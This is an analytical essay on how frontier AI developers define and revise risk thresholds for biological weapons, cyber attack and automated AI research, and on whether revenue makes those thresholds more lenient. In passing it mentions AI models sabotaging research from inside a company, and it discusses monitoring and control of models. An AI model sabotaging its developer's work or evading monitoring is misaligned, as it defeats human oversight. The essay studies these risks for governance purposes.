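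Anthropic's plans mostly let its research continue. One is to find ways around its safeguards more effectively than the outside participants in its reward programmes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this in October 2026, ahead of schedule, by building an automated system and comparing its results with those of the programmes. The comparison concerned filters for biological weapons. This work is useful, but it doesn't slow AI research or make it easier to supervise.

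OpenAI's monitoring requires 20% extra computation, which suggests that logging and analysing all critical AI development could be a real burden. Moving work onto isolated networks would also be expensive, and Anthropic says in its roadmap that it is sceptical it can do so within the next one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

One clause in the current policy could still delay Anthropic's work. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model (one that it concludes has crossed the AI research threshold) and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The clause doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure of its lead, and clear evidence will be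 hard to get because developers rarely know what their rivals are about to build.

Anthropic may also be able to avoid outside review despite its November declaration. Such review is compulsory for a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a highly capable model. Anthropic attributes crossing the threshold to its rate of progress and to models that don't exist yet, so it could argue that no current model triggers the review. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

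OpenAI has the opposite combination, a threshold that is hard to reach and a severe consequence for reaching it. If OpenAI had been moving at Anthropic's October 2026 pace, it would have been less than halfway to a fivefold speed-up and would not have had to halt anything because of that pace. At most, it would have had to protect its model's weights, as the High level requires. That helps against theft but does nothing about a model that sabotages research from inside the company. Anthropic observed in 2025 that the threats at its lower level mostly involved internal sabotage and didn't depend on stolen weights.

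### Poor proxies or moving lines

Anthropic's best defence is that the early thresholds measured the wrong thing. They used AI's ability to replace a junior researcher, which isn't dangerous in itself, as a proxy for the point when AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow. Nobody in 2024 knew how long before that point the ability would arrive.

Anthropic also had little financial reason to drop the lower level. It already had the required security in place, so if a model had crossed that level, the company would mainly have had to make the written case about misaligned models. It had just published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for sabotage, which covered some of the same material.

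Critics can reply that Anthropic changed its rules twice just as its models came close to them. It dropped the lower level in the same month that it struggled to rule that level out for Opus 4.6. The July revision took effect a week before the assessment date in the August report on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic finished training one of those models, Model 2, that same month. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi complains that the February rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

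The timing of the revisions is suspicious, but a developer acting in good faith would revise its thresholds at much the same times as one acting in bad faith, because people find the flaws in a definition when they try to apply it, which happens when a model gets close. The direction of the revisions is more informative. A company that was only correcting mistakes should sometimes find that a threshold was too lenient, but Anthropic's February and July revisions both made it harder to establish that a model had crossed one.

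Anthropic could also have kept the earlier threshold it dropped in February but required lighter safeguards. In its current policy, it suggests that adding thresholds that are easier to measure and trigger less demanding safeguards may be sensible. The dropped threshold would have fitted that description fairly well.

The most direct evidence of commercial pressure comes from Anthropic's own reasons for the February rewrite. GovAI reports that one reason was a perverse incentive in the old policy, which discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had reached a higher threshold because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is the mechanism that the revenue view describes. However, it doesn't prove that Anthropic ever misread a result for this reason, and a pause would mean falling behind in safety research as well as losing revenue.

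The incentive model predicts that a developer will declare a threshold crossed more readily once the safeguards cost less. Anthropic removed the most expensive consequences of crossing the threshold in February and declared it met in November, based on a forecast. Its research had also sped up a great deal by then, so it might have made the declaration anyway. Under the 2025 policy, though, the same statement in the prospectus would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against states before training or deploying such a model, unless it invoked the exception for competitors.

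## Biological weapons thresholds as the comparison case

Critics who call the thresholds for cyber attack and AI research lenient are usually comparing them with a stricter category, most often biological weapons. Biology earns developers little, so the revenue view predicts that they will set low thresholds there, apply safeguards early and have no reason to loosen either. The first two predictions fit what developers did in 2025. The third fits less well, because in May 2026 Anthropic rewrote one of its two biological thresholds after admitting that many models already met its literal wording.

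### Much the same lower threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that help people without rare skills. Anthropic's covers significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help to novices with some relevant training. Google DeepMind's covers help to people with low or moderate resources, if that help adds severe expected harm.

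A model can reach these thresholds by assisting a person, whereas Anthropic's threshold for AI research comes at a much later stage of development.

Anthropic also promises more for models that reach a biological threshold than for models that could sabotage its work. According to GovAI, the company will keep its classifiers, access controls and security measures for biology whatever its competitors do. For the latter, it promises only to describe the models' capabilities and how it monitors them.

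Biological thresholds therefore look stricter, but nobody can yet show that developers tolerate less expected harm in biology. Anterola and colleagues tried to express both cyber and biological thresholds as expected harm. They produced a rough estimate for cyber attacks but found too little evidence on biology to support any number.

### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger biological safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution that summer with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, and then with GPT-5. It treated both as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that either could help a novice cause severe harm.

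Anthropic was similarly unsure whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold, but decided that it had not, the opposite of its decision on biological weapons. This is one of the strongest comparisons for the view that commercial value makes thresholds more lenient, because restricting AI research would lose Anthropic more revenue than restricting biology. However, Anthropic also produced an extra sabotage report for Opus 4.6, so its actions in the two cases differed less than its conclusions did.

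Early safeguards also make a developer's later judgements easier. Once the classifiers are running on every powerful model, the developer loses little by admitting that the next one may be dangerous. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model crosses the lower biological threshold, and applied strong classifiers anyway. It added that it may analyse a threshold in less detail if the necessary safeguards are already in place.

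Anthropic's practice was less strict than its policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

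Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Its own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, and concluded that similar failures were now more likely to exist. The gap looks accidental, but a company can have a strict threshold and still leave a large gap in its safeguards, even in the category it seems to take most seriously.

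### What the laboratory trial can show

A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers divided 153 novices into a group that could use AI models from mid-2025 and a group that had the internet without these models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. With groups of roughly equal size, these percentages correspond to about four and five people.

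The trial is good evidence that those models didn't turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers. If AI had made success ten times as likely, about 50 people in the AI group would have finished. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore probably applied their safeguards before models posed much of the danger that the lower thresholds describe, as we would expect if the thresholds were strict.

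The study could easily have missed a smaller effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The models might therefore have doubled the novices' success rate, and doubling a small chance of catastrophe would matter a great deal.

The result is also weak evidence about current models. By August 2026 Anthropic believed its model Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biology PhD graduates to construct scenarios with the model's help and had the scenarios assessed for feasibility. Such a test can show that a plan is good, but not whether anyone could carry it out.

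This difference may explain why Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached a more alarming conclusion in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. A novice may lack the skill to follow a model's sound guidance, but an experienced team, which the trial didn't include, might follow it easily.

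### The upper threshold that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic's upper threshold concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers. In March 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes. Anthropic replaced states with a broader group of attackers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and kept that threshold in the April 2026 version. The table compares the April threshold with the wording Anthropic adopted on 26 May.

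| | April 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help that counts | "Significantly help" attackers | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
| Who receives it | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
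| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, the model must let the team complete work from start to finish that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. That is much harder than helping significantly. However, the new threshold is stricter about damage, since it includes weapons no more harmful than COVID-19.

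#### A bad proxy corrected

In April, before it changed the text, Anthropic said publicly that under "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met the condition about significant help, because they made attackers generally more productive. It said it would probably revise the condition to require what it had originally meant, a major change in what attackers could do.

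The old wording was too broad. A model that saves a research team several hours a week by summarising papers arguably helps the team significantly, but that isn't a new level of danger. Anthropic also pointed out that the upper threshold would be meaningless if it described the same ability as the lower one. It was already testing whether Mythos Preview could match a top research team, and concluded that the model could not because of weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgement.

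#### A threshold moved once reached

Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' terms. But in its own changelog, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold. Two weeks later, in June, it judged that its new model Mythos 5 did not cross the revised upper threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than before and said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

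Those words are very close to the old threshold. Under it, Anthropic might still have argued that the resulting weapons would not do damage far beyond COVID-19, but it would have had much more trouble explaining why the model did not meet the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's August risk report took the same position, saying that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new definition.

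Reviewing that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) agrees that a model substituting for scarce human expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that Anthropic now ignores other routes to the same harm. He predicts that developers will change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would allow such changes on good evidence, but thinks developers should sometimes keep following a rule they have come to consider mistaken, despite the drawbacks, because otherwise a promise made in advance doesn't bind anyone once it becomes inconvenient. His objection is especially relevant to biological thresholds because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* uses biological capabilities to illustrate if-then commitments.

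#### What the change was worth

Anthropic gained little immediate revenue from the new wording. At the upper threshold, it plans to extend its existing biological protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. But when it released Fable 5, the general version of Mythos 5, it blocked almost all biology questions without declaring the threshold crossed, so it had little room to extend the protections further.

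The wording did leave Anthropic free to relax those protections later. If a company adopts a safeguard voluntarily while its model is below a threshold, it can narrow the safeguard without breaking a commitment.

The revision resembles Anthropic's changes to its AI research threshold. In both cases, a model came close to the threshold, and Anthropic decided that the definition was wrong and replaced it with one that was harder to meet. Biology earns the company much less than AI research is worth to it, so the similarity suggests that Anthropic tends to revise thresholds when models approach them, whether or not much money is at stake. The evidence is imperfect because Anthropic was already trying to sell more to biologists.

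The new threshold also remains hard to test. In September, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, discusses how much that conclusion depends on tests that require a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for this threshold in May.

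### Severity and low revenue point the same way

The main rival explanation is that developers are strict about biology because an attack could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. A pathogen may keep spreading after an attack, whereas a software company can repair the flaw that attackers used. Anthropic justifies Fable 5's restrictions by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

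A developer that cared only about how severe the harm could be would apply strong biological safeguards. So would a developer that cared only about revenue, because the safeguards would lose it few sales. Avoiding stigma is another reason to apply them. Since all three motives lead to the same behaviour, past strictness in biology can't show which of them developers acted on.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that blocking nearly all biology requests let the company offer the model to users outside biology. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

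Invented figures suggest that this was a good bargain. If biology makes up 1% of the work in a $20 billion business, and the developer loses all of that revenue, the block costs $200 million a year, or about $17 million a month. That is far less than the earlier upper estimate of $1.8 billion for a month's delay to new models. The actual cost would be lower, because Fable 5 passes blocked questions to Opus 5, a less capable model, and many customers will accept its answer. Strictness in biology thus helped Anthropic sell coding and other services sooner, though a company worried only about pandemics might have made the same decision.

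Other categories make it easier to tell whether revenue or severity drives the thresholds. Automated AI research is both severely dangerous and commercially valuable, and Anthropic has loosened its threshold for it and reduced the requirements that apply once the threshold is crossed. That fits the revenue explanation better than the severity one, although the threshold is also unusually hard to define. Nuclear weapons are severely dangerous and bring in no revenue, yet OpenAI dropped its threshold for them too, so neither motive explains every decision.

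### A growing market for biology

Biology may soon be a better test, because its low revenue may not last. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a product for researchers, in June 2026. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now* that it brings together more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. The company's head of sales strategy for health care and life sciences told the launch audience that Claude could now "run the work" of research and development in the field.

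Anthropic is also trying to attract scientists who can't pay much. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 of them one-year subscriptions, some free and others for $15 a month. The subscriptions won't earn Anthropic much soon, but some scientists may become paying customers, and many will want fewer restrictions.

If revenue drives leniency, biological safeguards should loosen as revenue from biology grows. In the earlier model of the incentive, biology earned $0.5 billion a year and the developer tolerated $1 billion of yearly harm. If revenue rose to $5 billion and nothing else changed, the developer would tolerate $10 billion. But if the safeguards are strict because a pandemic would be so severe, higher revenue should make no difference, since a pandemic would be just as deadly.

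Anthropic has already loosened the safeguards somewhat. On 7 August it announced that Fable 5 now passes about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. The change should mostly benefit doctors, nurses and people who ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

Anthropic achieved this by rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, as The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* also describes. The classifier still blocks harmful requests and dual-use work, including virology, toxicology and molecular design. Answering a question about a blood test adds almost nothing to the danger, so most of this change makes the classifier more precise rather than more tolerant of harm. But Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests it blocks in case some are harmful. It acknowledges that skilled attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary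 research, so a narrower margin gives them a somewhat better chance of getting past the classifier.

The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions an access programme for biology that the company developed with the US government.

Exemptions for biologists predate this sales campaign. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to adjust safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. By May 2025 it was letting some customers use models without the biological classifiers, after manually vetting each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. Trusted access therefore can't have originated as a response to Claude Science, although commercial pressure could still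 affect how many customers pass the checks.

Further loosening would not prove a commercial motive either, since someone concerned only with the public good would also accept some additional risk in return for new treatments. It would be stronger evidence if a large drug company received exemptions that an equally careful university laboratory did not. Anthropic would also find it harder to justify allowing dual-use work by customers it hadn't checked, since those are the customers who pose the danger.

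Anthropic has not loosened its biological filter on its most capable models. It kept its existing biological safeguards when it released Fable 5.1, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* still names biology as one of the reasons for restricting the company's strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, but none of those cases involved Fable or Mythos models. The report covers only a few weeks after the classifier changed and describes selected cases, so it is weak evidence that the looser filter is safe.

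Anthropic could also become more lenient without changing its filters. Fable 5 passes dual-use questions to Opus 5, and Anthropic will presumably replace Opus 5 with better models. If it doesn't strengthen the safeguards on those replacements, the fallback model may eventually give unvetted users the help that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer through Fable 5.

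## Ways to test for commercial pressure and to limit it

A growing market for biology may one day show whether revenue loosens thresholds, but researchers could already run a more systematic test on the changes developers have made since 2023.

### Rating the changes without knowing the revenue

Researchers would first list every change to a risk category, to a threshold's wording or to what a developer must do after a model crosses the threshold. One revision can make some rules stricter and others more lenient, so each change would get its own entry. Raters would compare the old and new wording and score each change from −2 (much stricter) to +2 (much more lenient), based on how much expected harm could build up before safeguards were required.

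The readers shouldn't know what a category earns, or that the study is about money. This is hard, because nobody can hide that a threshold concerns pathogens, and many readers would guess that coding earns more than biology. Experts in aviation or drug safety might do better than people who follow AI companies, because they know how safety rules work but probably haven't taken sides on AI thresholds.

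At least two people should rate each change, and they should agree more often than they would by guessing. A common measure of this is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80% of the changes, and would have agreed on 40% by guessing, κ is 0.67, which is fairly good. If κ were near zero, the idea of a "more lenient" change would be too vague to study in this way.

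A separate group would rate the category's commercial value (including its value to the developer's own work), the severity of the worst harm, and how close the developer's best model was to the old threshold. The group should also rate how hard the risk is to measure, since this difficulty explains more of OpenAI's removals than revenue does.

The revenue view predicts that threshold changes will be more lenient in commercially valuable categories, even when the changes are otherwise similar. If developers were only correcting poor definitions, we would expect changes in every category when a model came close to the threshold, and we would expect some to make it stricter.

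#### Too few companies

The result would be weak evidence either way. Suppose the list contains 30 changes by four developers. Changes by the same developer resemble one another because mostly the same people wrote them. If the correlation between any two changes by the same developer is 0.3, the 30 changes carry about as much information as ten independent ones. Revenue and leniency would then need a correlation of nearly 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, so the study would probably miss a moderate commercial bias.

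Comparing whole companies doesn't help much, because there are only four developers to compare. Even if all four had loosened thresholds more for their most lucrative category than for biology, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen if each developer were equally likely to go either way. The comparison would still be worth making, if only because it would stop critics and defenders from picking only the examples that suit them.

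#### Evidence that would count for more

A change to a threshold made just before a valuable model would have crossed it is more informative about commercial pressure than an average over many small edits. This holds only if the model's results meet the old wording but not the new one, and a release or some research depends on the difference.

Suppose developers under commercial pressure make such a change in 40% of the cases where a valuable model approaches a threshold, while developers correcting honest mistakes do so in 20%. Somebody who started out undecided should be 67% confident of commercial pressure after one such change, and 80% confident after an independent one at another company. (The percentages are invented.)

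The evidence of commercial pressure would be much stronger if the developer left an equally flawed definition unchanged in a category that earned little. Anthropic rewrote its biological threshold two months before it loosened its AI research threshold, which makes the second change less suspicious.

Researchers could also look for a model whose test results were equally unclear in two categories, and check whether the developer interpreted them in its own favor only in the lucrative category. The bank studies similarly compared two estimates for the same borrower.

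Internal documents could be better evidence than any of the methods above. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over its records, a few emails about why it changed a threshold might be more informative than 30 ratings.

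### Putting cyber thresholds on one scale

Rating the changes to a threshold shows whether it became more lenient, but not how lenient it was to begin with. Anterola and colleagues try to estimate this in their July 2026 proposal for common thresholds. For each kind of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this for a world without AI and for a world with the model, then add up the differences.

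In an invented example, criminals attempt 1,000 intrusions a year and succeed in 10% of them. Each successful intrusion does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. A new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 12%, which adds $80 million of damage and brings the total to $180 million.

The calculation then multiplies the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher than 1 if anyone can download the weights. With a factor of 0.05 for vetted customers, the $80 million becomes $4 million.

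Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73% of this would come from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and the rest from more skilled attackers. They compare the total with a $1 billion benchmark from California's law. To stay below that benchmark, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. An auditor could test whether a given set of identity checks and filters achieves that.

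#### How much the dollar figures can bear

The authors warn that their inputs are their own estimates, chosen for illustration. They have no source for the release factors, and they adjusted their figures for each kind of attack so the total matched an outside estimate of worldwide cyber damage. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten. At its lower end, the added harm would be about $14 billion instead of $67.9 billion.

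The calculation also ignores defenders' use of AI. If defenders prevented 75% of the added harm from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from California's law, where it applies to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a year of mostly small ones. Anterola and colleagues firmly defend only the conclusion that the harm from public access to such a model would exceed the benchmark.

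#### A threshold that doesn't depend on them

The proposed minimum threshold uses a test instead of a dollar figure. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model could complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack at all, using a fixed amount of computation. Fixing the amount matters because models get further with more computation. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April 2026.

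The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This is meant to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the outcome, but a single success is always enough to meet the requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.25%.

The number of attempts matters more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty. A developer that could choose ten would usually avoid crossing the threshold. The paper recommends fixing the number in advance, and it would be safer for someone other than the developer to set it.

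### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall chance of success is the product of six probabilities. Some stages have alternative routes, which makes them easier than they look. For example, two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works.

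No defensible values were found for this model. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the yearly number is effectively zero, nobody has measured the chance of completing all six stages, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts would have to estimate every input, and they would lack the records of real attacks that can be used to correct bad estimates in cyber security.

No existing test can replace the missing data either. Some biology tests have become too easy for current models, others cover only part of the process, and the most relevant trials come from a single company, so outsiders can't repeat them.

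The paper describes a possible future threshold that could apply when a model at least doubles an attacker's estimated chance of success, as long as the improvement comes at the stages where materials and hands-on skill are the main obstacles. Improvements in planning would not count because models already do well there.

Excluding planning needs a better argument, since doubling any one factor in a product doubles the result. If a model raised the chance of a sound plan from 40% to 80%, attacks would succeed twice as often even if the laboratory work stayed just as hard. It is safe to ignore planning only if attackers are already almost certain to get it right.

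### A speed limit for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the rate of progress because they have no historical cases from which to estimate harm. A model would cross their proposed threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. This threshold is compatible with the wording at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An auditor would choose benchmarks with several years of scores, work out the trend and check whether new models' scores depart from it.

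Research at five times the normal speed for three months produces 12 extra months of progress, the same as doubling the speed for a year, as in Anthropic's threshold. But gaining that much in three months takes much more capable models, so the common threshold is close to OpenAI's Critical level.

A shared minimum built from developers' existing thresholds can stop one developer from becoming more lenient than the rest. But if commercial pressure has already loosened all of their thresholds, the minimum will be too lenient as well.

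### What laws and codes take out of developers' hands

A developer decides which categories to include, how to word thresholds, which tests to run, how to judge unclear results, what safeguards to require and when to revise the text. Existing rules limit some of these decisions much more than others.

| Rule | Discretion it removes or reduces | Discretion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Categories, because signatories must assess four kinds of risk | Wording, most tests, first judgement of results, choice of safeguards |
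| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Categories in part, through a common definition of catastrophic harm | Wording, tests, judgement, safeguards |
| Audits, as under Illinois' SB 315 | Judgement of results, if auditors can see the evidence | Categories, wording, safeguards, timing of revisions |
| Duty to justify revisions | Revising without explanation | Whether and when to revise, and everything else |

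#### The European code

The EU Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess the risks of cyber attack, loss of control and harmful manipulation, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. As a signatory, Anthropic must assess cyber risk for European regulators even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold.

Signatories to the code still define their own risk levels, although they have to justify them. The code treats automated AI research as a capability that may contribute to other risks, rather than as one of its four risks. Developers therefore have the most freedom in the category that may be worth the most to them.

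#### California and New York

California and New York both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore can't reserve the word "catastrophic" for the end of civilisation in its compliance documents. But the definition specifies only the harm to avoid, not how capable a model must be before safeguards apply.

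California's definition also treats the categories differently. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it covers a cyber attack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A model that made human hackers far more effective could fall outside that part of the definition. Lawmakers don't earn revenue from coding tools, so commercial interest isn't necessary to produce a looser rule for cyber security, unless developers' lobbying influenced the wording.

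#### Justifying a revision

California also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would help the rating exercise by giving researchers a stated reason for every important change. But it wouldn't do much to prevent developers from making thresholds more lenient. Anthropic published its reasons for the July 2026 revision, which still made the threshold more lenient.

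A stricter rule could delay any loosening of a threshold by six months unless an outside body approved it. A developer could still correct a bad definition, but it would gain little by doing so just before a release. However, the developer would sometimes have to keep following a rule that everyone knew was mistaken.

#### Who draws the line

None of these rules sets the threshold itself. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers set it with outside experts and the public sector, and leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds.

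A margin of safety could require a developer to act whenever the upper end of a credible range crosses the threshold, so that uncertainty favors caution rather than the developer. The simple calculation for Anthropic's research gave a range of 1.2 to 2.1 against a threshold of 2. Under this rule, that result would have been enough to require action, and nobody would have needed to argue about the central estimate of 1.7.

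### Who chooses the auditor

Audits could make it harder for a developer to interpret its results leniently, but an auditor who depends on the developer for work also has a commercial interest. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, shows how much this interest can affect audits.

Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

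Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The repeated measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

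The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't credit the whole improvement to the method of payment. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much.

An AI version could charge every developer a fee, use the money to pay evaluators and let a public body assign them. With only a handful of qualified evaluators, assignment would be less random than in Gujarat, and an evaluator might still hope for a job at the company. Repeating the measurements would also be harder. A second team can rerun a simulated cyber attack, but it can't measure how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

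Readings just below a limit are a useful warning sign in AI as well. Anthropic has twice had a result of 1.97 against a threshold of 2. METR calculated one, for the speed of research, and Anterola and colleagues report the other, from a biology trial with Claude Opus 4.5. Two such results could easily be chance, particularly as the trial was small and biology earns Anthropic little, but a long series would be harder to explain that way.

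### The calls of 30 November 2026

A developer can be honest about its results and still fear losing customers by being cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI both addressed this problem on 30 November 2026.

#### Anthropic's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks companies can partly counteract it by competing on safety. When recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem like a good fit, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

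Amodei also wants legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that the public is at risk if even one company abandons its voluntary commitments. His outline has five parts, described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

- Developers would have to assess risks before training or using a frontier model internally, as well as before releasing it.
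- Government agencies or approved third parties would test and audit models.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- Authorities could block the training or release of a model that reached a certain capability level without matching safeguards.

The last part would restrict developers most. If the authorities also defined the levels and the safeguards, developers would lose most of their discretion over wording, judgement and consequences. Amodei's text is an early outline, so it doesn't yet define either.

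The gap between the waiting period Anthropic has adopted and the one it would accept gives a rough idea of how much competition restrains it. The company is trying out a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety research, but would accept 60 to 90 days if the law imposed it on everyone. In a six-month development cycle, 14 days is 8% of the time, while 60 to 90 days is a third to a half.

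#### OpenAI's proposal

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI proposes common thresholds, each requiring proof of adequate safeguards, so that careful companies don't lose out to faster competitors. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI says its own September pause hurt its competitive position. In the earlier incentive model, common rules would make safeguards cheaper because customers could no longer leave for a less careful rival, so the developer would tolerate less harm.

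OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better. A model that gave the correct continuation a probability of one in eight every time would have a perplexity of 8. Such a threshold isn't divided into risk categories, so a developer couldn't set a looser one for its most profitable capability.

The proposal has other weaknesses. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its model much more capable without approaching the limit. OpenAI has published perplexity figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

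#### Rules that leading companies help to write

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Others suspect that leading companies want rules that would protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that large developers can afford "armies of lawyers" and would use regulation to shut out newcomers, as Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports. He also objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping regulators in check. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage.

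The worry about cost is reasonable. If compliance costs $100 million a year, that is 0.25% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not one that is about to catch up with Anthropic.

Whether a threshold favours the leading companies also depends on where it is set. A leader gains most from a threshold that its own models have already crossed, because it has built the safeguards and newcomers would still have to pay for them. A limit that no model has reached would hold back the leader first and give the others time to catch up. OpenAI's proposal looks more like the second kind, but a company that knows what its next model will score has an advantage in negotiating where to set the limit.
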